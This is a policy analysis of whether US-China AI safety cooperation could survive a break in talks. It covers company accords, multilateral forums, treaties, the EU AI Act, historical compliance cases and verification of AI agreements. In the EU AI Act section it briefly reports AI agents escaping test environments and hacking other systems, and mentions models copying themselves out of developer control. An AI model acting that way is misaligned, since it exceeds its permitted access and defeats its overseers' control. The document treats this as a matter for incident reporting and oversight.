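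The laboratories could contribute most through shared testing. They let the US government evaluate their models, but a joint test with Chinese specialists could expose methods to the companies they accuse of copying their models through distillation. The laboratories also can't make this decision entirely on their own. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

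### Promises by the companies themselves

At the end of September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord creates no new legal duty, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

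On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates. The companies are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

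In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed similar safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close government ties. They promised to create safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour and be more open about what the models can do.

Zhipu, now called Z.AI, had gone further that May, when it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in signing international commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. The White House Accord has firmer dates and more detail about who checks whom, but its four commitments do not include a promise to stop development or deployment.

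Practices like these could continue even if the two governments broke off talks. Google's deadline for hiring an auditor does not depend on Alibaba, and a company has its own reasons to prevent a disaster, including avoiding lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. Similar teams and tests in both countries would also help specialists understand each other if official talks resumed.

Companies can follow similar practices without telling each other anything. The incident channel would need companies to report incidents to their own governments, and none of the accord's four commitments requires them to do so.

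The practices could also weaken after a break. An American laboratory that suspected its Chinese rivals of cutting back on tests would be tempted to do the same, and would have fewer contacts to help it find out whether it was right. Published audits would give both sides something to check, but the accord's signatories have promised only to hire auditors, not to publish their findings.

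## Allies, other states and existing treaties

Other governments can make the companies' safety promises more valuable by legally requiring any company that wants to operate in their territory to show the results of those promises. They can also vote, lobby and withhold help, but most have limited influence because they need Washington or Beijing more than either needs them.

### What other governments can bargain with

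The Netherlands has the most concentrated leverage because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Washington stopped ASML from selling them to China in 2019 and extended the restriction to some older machines in October 2023, according to Asia Times (2026). The ban works through Dutch export licences, so the Dutch government could in principle offer China some relief, but so far it has used this power on Washington's behalf. A Dutch threat to cut off American chip companies over a lapsed AI dialogue would not be credible.

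Countries with spare electricity and land can host data centres, and a host could require operators to report serious incidents even if Washington and Beijing had stopped talking. But data centres need chips, and under the November rule a host such as Malaysia or Thailand might have to wait for an American licence if it displeased Washington.

Access to AI models creates a similar dependence. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that some specialists at a July discussion said many of Washington's technology partners wanted reassurance about access to the best American models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

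Poorer countries have some influence over China because they vote at the United Nations and can give or deny Beijing the recognition it wants as a leader of the developing world. They have much less influence over the Trump administration, which has several times voted with only a handful of other states on AI. The European Union has more influence over Chinese and American companies because its market is large.

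### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States after the Miami summit in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in his home region on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four proposed safeguards. People would stay in control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits.

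The compact needs approval from both Washington and Beijing. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, reports that Britain is likely to avoid any big move in Miami and start with private talks. One person familiar with the British discussions suggested something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would make an agreement easier to reach, but it would do little for US-China cooperation if it left out either country.

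Trump has already used the US presidency of the G20 to promote light-touch AI rules. In September all the members, including China, endorsed the American "Carolina Principles", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. These non-binding guidelines favour separate rules for each sector and discourage governments from creating new AI regulators. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally in Miami.

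The two plans could still fit together. Under the White House Accord, American companies already hire outside auditors, and Xi has said that AI should always remain under human control. Britain could probably write a text that both presidents would sign, as long as it left out who checks the auditors and what control means. Even a text that vague would let the 19 other G20 members complain if either country abandoned its promises. But commercial hacking continued after the G20 endorsed the 2015 promise on it.

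Britain is also badly placed to put pressure on Washington, and has more to lose in a dispute than the United States does. It joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In September 2026, according to an Armenian report from InfoCom, the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. According to the same report, British officials worried that signing formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House. That week Burnham was due to announce a partnership on military AI with the Pentagon, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

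Other allies have been bolder. At the UN that month, Finland and Norway led a declaration on keeping advanced AI under human control. It proposed a system of global oversight, and InfoCom reports that 22 countries adopted it, but not the United States or Britain. Australia signed it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the UN how OpenAI's agents had breached Australia's health data. Such incidents give allies their own reason to want a working incident channel, and they may want to be part of it.

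### Government testing institutes

Britain has technical expertise to offer through its government testing institute. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the institute's yearly budget at eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives about $10 million. Both belong to an international network of government testing bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member.

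In 2025 China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research institutions. Werbach (2025) notes in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that the Trump administration has narrowed the institutes' work to cybersecurity and to whether AI systems behave as their makers intend. Those are the subjects on which China is most likely to share US concerns, so this change may have made it easier to involve China.

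The network could invite Chinese specialists to compare test methods without needing a promise from either president. Such contacts might survive a break in the official talks, as the unofficial dialogues did. But members can freely download and test Chinese open-weight models, whereas they need the cooperation of the companies and, lately, the White House to test the strongest American ones. Beijing would have reason to object if a network it had not joined published the faults of Chinese models but could not examine American ones.

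### Votes, summits and declarations

Washington and Beijing have both accepted a few international statements on AI, but more often one or both have stayed out.

| Process | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit in The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed the statement | Endorsed the statement |
| Bletchley declaration on AI risks, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| American-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it | Stayed out |
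| Military AI summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed the statement | Stayed out |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Voted against | Neither opposed it nor abstained |
| Military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| UN scientific panel on AI, February 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour |
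| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | Stayed out | Led it |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | Proposed them | Endorsed them |

The three statements that the United States and China both accepted were general and non-binding. Support for the military AI summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began, has shrunk. About 60 countries endorsed the statement at each of the first two summits, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in Spain signed. The separate American declaration of 2023 had 55 endorsements by April 2025 (Camp and Bachman, 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

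The US position on military AI at the UN changed with the administration. In November 2024 only North Korea and Russia opposed a resolution on military AI, and the United States was not among the six countries that abstained (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later the United States voted against a new resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Most US allies had not changed their position, so their support for the process was evidently not enough to keep the new administration committed to it.

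The General Assembly also passed a resolution demanding that states keep "human control and oversight" over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025)). The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China did not oppose it, so it must have abstained.

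A government could vote against the resolution and still keep its Lima promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution applied to whole command systems, including those where AI might sort satellite images or route messages, and it came from states that have no nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese experts. It could give both governments a shared account of the risks, though it has no power to inspect models. Brookings reports that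 the UN's wider dialogue on AI governance, which the United States attended only at working level, has a mandate for just one more meeting.

### American resistance and Chinese suspicion

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was responding to this kind of activity when he said that dialogue with China must not drift toward global governance. Stan reports that he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press.

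The practical argument for the administration's position is that two governments can agree on wording more easily than 193 can, and a channel for urgent warnings does not need many members. The talks with China also advanced in the same year that Washington voted against UN bodies. If allies tried to make the incident channel the first step toward a global regime, they could give Kratsios and others a reason to oppose it.

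Pressure from other countries could unite the United States and China against those countries. Werbach thinks the two governments might jointly resist limits on state uses of AI such as facial recognition.

Beijing has built its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Brookings. Asia Times counts 28 nations, mainly developing countries, as China's AI partners, which would match if the Brookings figure includes China. No Western country signed. The specialists in the Brookings discussion saw few African participants or high-level signatories, and described the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. Still, China has told these countries that it will help them share in AI's benefits, so it would be embarrassed if it concealed a Chinese company's AI accident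 from them.

The United States has Pax Silica, a group formed in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU. Its declaration is non-binding and concerns supply chains, but its members include governments that Washington has asked to help restrict Chinese access to chip technology.

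To Beijing, American allies' coordination on AI safety may look much like their coordination on chips. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, according to Business Standard. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times who does not speak for the government, argues that Washington wants global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. An appeal from Pax Silica's members to keep the AI talks going would probably strengthen such suspicions. Beijing might find the same appeal harder to dismiss if it came from Brazil or Indonesia.

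### What existing treaties require of AI

No treaty that binds both the United States and China deals specifically with AI, but several restrict what either may do with it, because a ban on an act usually still applies when AI helps carry it out.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids the five recognised nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". It also forbids them to help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, so a government that supplied such a state with an AI system to design warheads would breach the treaty. But the treaty does not regulate how the nuclear powers command their own weapons. The drafters had other states and groups in mind as recipients, and no nuclear power reads the clause as covering software, although one could argue that handing a launch decision to software transfers control to a recipient.

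The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1975 and China joined in 1984, applies more directly. Members may never develop or keep germs or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore covers any pathogen that an AI system designs for use as a weapon. Each member must also take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent such work on its territory.

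How that duty applies to AI companies is less clear. A model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous is not a germ or a toxin, and members have never agreed that the convention obliges them to test models before release. The convention also has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Security Council Resolution 1540, which has bound all UN members since 2004, overlaps substantially with the protocol that Bessent described after the Beijing summit. It bars states from helping terrorists or other non-state groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to outlaw attempts to get such weapons and to control related materials and technology. If the AI talks collapsed, both governments would still have these duties, but they would lose a place to agree on which AI abilities need controls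 and to warn each other when a model seems to have them.

The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage. Commanders must also do everything feasible to check that a target is military. The United States and China are both bound by the Geneva Conventions of 1949. China has also joined the 1977 protocol that sets out many of these rules in detail and requires states to review new weapons for legality. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of the rules and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

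These laws limit the harm a force may cause and require it to take precautions, but they do not require a person to approve each attack. An officer who accepts a machine's list of targets in a few seconds could break the duty to check them, even though a human was "involved" in the sense that Bessent described after Shenzhen. An autonomous weapon that reliably attacked only warships on the open sea might be lawful with nobody involved.

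Without a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, the United States and China for now rely on national policies, which each government can change on its own. An American military directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Brookings notes that Trump ordered an update to it in June. China has told other governments that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few armies would want one. Part of its definition is that nobody can switch the weapon off once it has started.

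Neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, and outsiders rarely see how commanders use AI systems. Fear of retaliation in kind probably does more than any court to enforce the laws of war between great powers.

### The 2026 NPT review conference

The members of the NPT came close to addressing AI in nuclear command at their four-week review of the treaty in New York in spring 2026. Early drafts of their final document called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported this and several wanted it to cover decisions to use the weapons explicitly. The Non-Aligned states, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea were among the supporters of some version of the language, according to Sethi and Samudra's *The NPT's Ownership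 Crisis* (2026).

Russia called the reference to AI unnecessary. On 21 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft without it. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the draft instead mentioned only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". Viet never put the last draft to a decision, mainly because members could not agree on wording about Iran. The conference therefore adopted nothing on AI, and the next one is not due until 2031.

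Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. The published evidence does not fully support that conclusion for the United States and China. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the language on human control, and no published source shows that the United States or China fought to remove it or to keep it, although both had accepted the principle in Lima. The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to join the final draft, which no longer mentioned human control (United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026)).

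States without nuclear weapons no longer had the leverage they had used in 1995, and the consensus rule let a single objector block all of them. They tried again that December, when the parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

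### The EU AI Act

The European Union, unlike the UN, can fine AI companies. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so OpenAI and Alibaba face the same rules there. A developer outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative inside it.

Under the EU AI Act, model developers face the strictest duties when their models pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. These duties still apply when a developer releases a model's weights openly, so they also cover the strongest Chinese open models.

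The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now examine models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

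The Act also defines a serious incident, which the US-China incident channel does not. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act adds serious security breaches, including a model copying itself out of its developer's control, and sets reporting deadlines of two to fifteen days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and no Chinese company was on the Commission's first list of signatories. The US and China could use these definitions without accepting European authority.

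If the bilateral talks stopped, the EU's AI Act would still give American and Chinese developers a reason to keep testing the models they sell in Europe. It would have the most influence on large American companies, which earn a lot in Europe and have offices and bank accounts that the Commission can reach. A Chinese laboratory that gives its models away may have little European income to protect, and the Commission cannot recall copies already downloaded. Companies can also exclude Europe, as Tencent has done by releasing some models under licences that do not apply in the EU.

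The models that worry governments most may fall outside the Act. It exempts military and national security uses, and models that exist solely for scientific research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, a company could keep a dangerous model in its laboratory for months without having to report it to European authorities.

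European politics could also weaken the rules. The EU has already postponed separate duties for high-risk AI, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European technology laws. A large fine on an American lab might renew that threat, especially if Chinese developers seemed to escape similar penalties.

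The incident channel would still be needed even with full compliance. A company's report goes to the Commission, which has to protect confidential information, so an American warning about an escaped agent would not automatically reach Beijing. But the Act lets the Commission share such information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. The EU could offer one to both governments while they are still talking.

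## When outside pressure has worked

The European Commission has been able to enforce its AI rules for only four months, so most evidence about outside pressure must come from older promises. The table lists the main ones, including the failures. Only the science agreement was both binding and in force, and it lapsed too.

| Promise | How long it held | Main stress point | Outside forces | Could outsiders see a breach? | Outcome |
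|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests | About 30 years so far | Trump's testing announcement, October 2025 | Weapons laboratories, NPT members, a signed treaty | Large tests yes, small ones often not | No open test; Washington alleges a small Chinese one |
| SALT II limits | About seven years | New submarine in 1985, 131st bomber in 1986 | NATO allies, Congress, peace movement | Mostly | Reagan gave up a submarine, then broke a limit |
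| Chinese limits on missile exports | Months to a few years each | F-16 sale to Taiwan, 1992 | Satellite companies, weakly | Whole missiles sometimes, parts rarely | Whole missiles stopped, parts continued |
| No hacking for trade secrets | About two years, in part | Trade conflict from 2017 | Hacked companies, other governments with the same promise | Break-ins often, their purpose rarely | Fewer thefts, better hidden |
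| Iran nuclear deal | Under three years | Sanctions waiver, spring 2018 | Britain, France, Germany | Yes | The United States left |
| Military talks | On and off since 1998 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Some American allies | Yes | Presidents agreed to resume after 467 days |
| Climate talks | On and off since 2014 | Pelosi's visit; Trump's return in 2025 | American states, companies, poorer countries | Yes | Resumed after 101 days, stopped under Trump |
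| Science agreement | 45 years before a lapse | Republican objections, 2023 | Scientists, some government agencies | Yes | Renewed in narrower form after 108 days |
| Geneva AI talks | One meeting | Change of president, 2025 | None visible | Yes | Lapsed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | Under three months | Possibly the November chip rule | Companies and allies, weakly | Missed meetings yes, unreported incidents mostly not | Undecided |

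There is good evidence in only two of these cases that outsiders swayed a government that might otherwise have decided differently. NATO allies and the Senate probably helped persuade Reagan to scrap the submarine in 1985, and the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obtained a deadline for the test ban in 1995. The threat of sanctions before the hacking promise also worked, but it came from the other party to the deal.

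### Testing six conditions

A government might be more likely to keep a promise if the promise is clear and public, if outsiders can detect a breach, or if an organised group would lose out if the promise ended. It might also help if allies have something the government wants, if restraint requires little sacrifice, or if unrelated disputes cannot disrupt the promise. Each condition has exceptions.

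The evidence is strongest for visibility, because it varied within single cases. China stopped exporting whole missiles of the restricted class while its firms went on selling parts. It has not openly tested a nuclear device since 1996, but may have tested a small one in secret. After 2015, clumsy computer break-ins became rarer while skilled ones continued. In each case the same government, under much the same pressure, showed more restraint where others could watch. But visibility was not the only difference. Missile parts, for example, stayed profitable when demand for whole missiles fell.

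Governments also break promises openly, as Reagan did with the bomber and Trump did with the Iran deal. Visibility does not make a government want limits, either. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting its central limits for a year, much as the superpowers had done with SALT II, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

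Clear wording helps outsiders recognise a breach. The SALT II limits, for example, were exact down to a single launcher. Vague wording gave China room to deliver M-11 missiles to Pakistan. But Chinese agencies broke the hacking promise even though it was unusually clear and both presidents had made it in public.

In nearly every case where a government showed restraint, it gave up little. Reagan's submarine was old, and American weapons laboratories do not need explosive tests. Yet the Geneva, military and climate talks required little more than officials' time, and all three stopped. A government that wants to protest can cancel a meeting the same day, lose little, and restore it when relations improve. Conducting a nuclear test to protest against an arms sale, by contrast, would be a far bigger step.

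That difference may explain why the halt to testing, which requires no meetings, survived several crises over Taiwan that interrupted official talks. Otherwise, insulation from other disputes is a poor guide to whether cooperation will succeed. China left the science agreement out of its countermeasures in 2022, but the agreement later ran into trouble in Washington. The current AI talks are tied to the trade truce, yet so far they have produced more than the Geneva talks, which Washington had treated as a separate, specialised channel.

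Allies had influence when they could still offer something Washington wanted. In 1985 it still wanted European support for its missiles and its position in the arms talks, and in 1995 the NPT's members had not yet made the treaty permanent. Britain, France and Germany opposed the American exit from the Iran deal, but could not offer Trump enough to change his mind.

Organised supporters had mixed results too. The weapons laboratories have a well-funded alternative to testing, and scientists helped defend the science agreement. Climate talks had far more supporters than military talks, but in 2026 only the military talks are taking place.

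Xinyuan Dai's *Why Comply?* (2005) offers one explanation for such differences. In Dai's game-theoretic model, a government's decision to comply depends on how much the affected groups can hurt it in elections and how much they know about what it is doing. Dai uses European agreements on acid rain as an example. The case of American satellite makers suggests that a group's interests matter as much as its strength, since they were influential and well informed, but enforcing China's missile promise would have lost them business.

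Dai's later paper, *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (2006), drops the assumption that all voters gain when their government complies. Without that assumption, democracy helps compliance only under some conditions, which depend on the competing groups. The political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013), discussing work by Stephen Chaudoin, notes that groups that would lose from compliance can organise too.

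Hospital patients and bank customers are among those who would gain most from the AI incident channel. They can vote, but they would rarely learn of an unreported incident. AI companies would know about it, but some would prefer to keep quiet. Neither group can directly influence Beijing through elections.

### What larger collections show

Ten cases cannot show how often non-binding promises survive. For *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built the largest collection of American non-binding agreements, partly by suing three government departments for their records. It contains more than 800 joint statements and over 2,400 documents of a more formal kind. The paper does not measure how often governments kept these agreements, and many agencies had no central record of what they had signed.

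The contents of these agreements suggest why many might need little enforcement. Of the formal documents, 57 per cent dealt with cooperation between regulators and 53 per cent with exchanging information, and many did both. Often neither side invests much that it would lose if the other stopped cooperating, so each can respond to a breach by stopping too. An American antitrust official told Bradley and colleagues that non-binding agreements can be "trust-building exercises", and that his office tended to use them with China. The AI dialogue fits this pattern.

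Washington had no theft of its own to resume if China broke its 2015 promise not to steal through hacking, so it could not retaliate in kind. Bradley and colleagues found that commitments in joint statements are usually too general to raise questions of compliance, but they name the 2015 promise as one of the exceptions.

A non-binding promise can still have force if the other side can punish a breach. In 2020 the United States made a non-binding agreement with the Taliban to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan, and later moved the deadline to 31 August 2021. President Biden said afterwards that the Taliban would probably have attacked American troops if they had stayed longer. Dai cites research by George Downs and others that found something similar in some US-Soviet arms agreements. These had no formal enforcement provisions, but each side expected a dramatic breach to bring punishment.

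### Promising what one already meant to do

Even a complete record of kept promises would be misleading because of selection bias, since governments choose which promises to make. Raustiala (2017) points out in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that some agreements demand little or just ratify the status quo. Suppose 100 governments promise not to build a weapon, and 90 of them never wanted it. If five of the other ten cheat, the compliance rate is 95 per cent, but the promise changed at most five decisions.

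Several promises described earlier seem to partly fit this pattern, including China's signature of the test ban treaty just after its last declared test, Reagan's early observance of SALT II and the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

Researchers studying the NPT have worked hard to correct for this problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 earlier statistical studies. Six linked the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. None could easily distinguish a country that joined because it did not want nuclear weapons from one that wanted them but was held back by joining.

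Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the treaty's effect in 2016. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with similar non-members. As CSIS reports, they put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. An unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse that result. But the most important factor is how much a government wants the bomb, and governments have more reason to hide that than any other factor.

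The finding is encouraging for arms control in general, but it is weaker evidence about AI because the AI promises, unlike the NPT, are not binding and have no inspectors.

Selection bias can also make outside pressure look less effective than it is, because allies and campaigners usually speak up when a promise is already in trouble. NATO ministers had little reason to lobby for the SALT II limits while Reagan was keeping to them without difficulty. A simple count would therefore find a lot of pressure on governments that later broke their promises, even if the pressure had helped.

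### Why rivals rarely agree to be checked

If visible breaches matter so much, governments could make their promises easier to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they often refuse. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating without exposing a country to its rival, and for many weapons no level of monitoring does both.

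Their model shows when a deal can work without inspections, using only what spies and satellites can see. If one ignores the discount on future payoffs, the state that might cheat will comply only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, before the rival can react, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than after being caught, and k is the cost of the effort.

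With invented values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, a λ of 0.1 makes the right side 3, and the deal can hold if the chance of detection is at least about 22 per cent. If λ is 0.3, the right side is 11 but the left side can never exceed 10, so even certain detection is not enough. This is a serious problem for promises about military AI, because a commander could within minutes stop asking officers to approve targets, whereas a battleship takes years to build.

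Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, whose construction spies and newspapers could follow from the time the keel was laid. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and inspections would have revealed how poorly stocked Britain's forces were. Satellites later made the first SALT agreement possible.

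The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were small and mobile. Washington first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a secondary role. They argue that hawks can block arms control mainly because no acceptable monitoring would convince them that it would deter cheating. That may explain why governments make so few agreements, but it is less helpful in explaining why they leave the ones they have made, since Reagan abandoned limits that satellites could largely check.

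Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that cooperation is hardest when a technology's military uses are difficult to tell from its civilian ones and both the armed forces and the wider economy depend on it. In this respect, AI is more like aircraft than battleships. For example, the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system.

### Nuclear safety exchanges

Some cooperation between rivals has needed little outside pressure because it also protected the country giving the help. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so Americans were safer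 if Soviet weapons had locks. The early designs were also simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) finds that transfers of this kind depend heavily on how complex the technology is. Engineers can describe a simple lock in a lecture, but they have to work side by side to transfer a complicated safety system, which is possible only if the two countries' scientists already trust each other.

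American and Chinese scientists had their own reasons to cooperate. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China was a latecomer eager to learn, and that the Americans wanted to resume ties that the Communist revolution had cut. In the 1990s the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear material. That work stopped at the end of the decade, after American allegations of Chinese nuclear espionage.

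In a later exchange, Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, including work on protection against nuclear terrorism (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). The two governments also opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), although specialists from both countries met at the centre in July.

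Mutual benefit was enough to start these exchanges but did not protect them from a spying scandal or growing rivalry. The American locks were less exposed to politics because nobody could take back a design once the Soviets had it. A training centre, by contrast, needs new funding and approval every year. A written AI safety method that one side gives the other might therefore do more lasting good than even a more ambitious joint programme.

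Technical cooperation is difficult because a method for making AI safer may also make it more capable. For that reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats discussing risk management and incident reporting as safer than cooperating on technical work. Bucknall and colleagues think research on verification could also suit rivals. A good precedent dates from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The 150-kiloton limit on underground tests finally took effect two years later.

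### Which AI promises could be checked today

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns large data centres. Baker and colleagues consider rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, the scale needed to train or widely deploy an advanced model. A verifier would have to confirm that the operator has described its work accurately and that nobody is doing undeclared work elsewhere.

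They describe six ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. These could start with relatively little preparation, but a loyal or frightened workforce could defeat the first two. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, or sensors that measure things like power use. None is ready yet to withstand a determined state.

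*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Power readings and cloud companies' billing records are usable now. Power readings can reveal a large computing site, but they do not show whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation. Software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

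Meters built into chips to count calculations are much further off. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work started now, enough chips would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI agents might speed up the design work, but companies would still have to replace the chips in their data centres.

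*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. With minor changes to existing equipment, inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The inspectors would not need to see any code.

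These methods would suit an agreement to slow or limit the training of powerful models, but Washington and Beijing have not made one. They are much less useful for the promises that already exist.

| AI promise | What outsiders could check now | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a regular dialogue | Whether delegations met, if either side announces it | Whether the exchange was candid |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that victims notice or employees reveal | Accidents that a company contained and kept quiet |
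| Exchange best practices for testing models | Published methods, and the behaviour of models anyone can download | Whether a company used those methods on a model it has not released |
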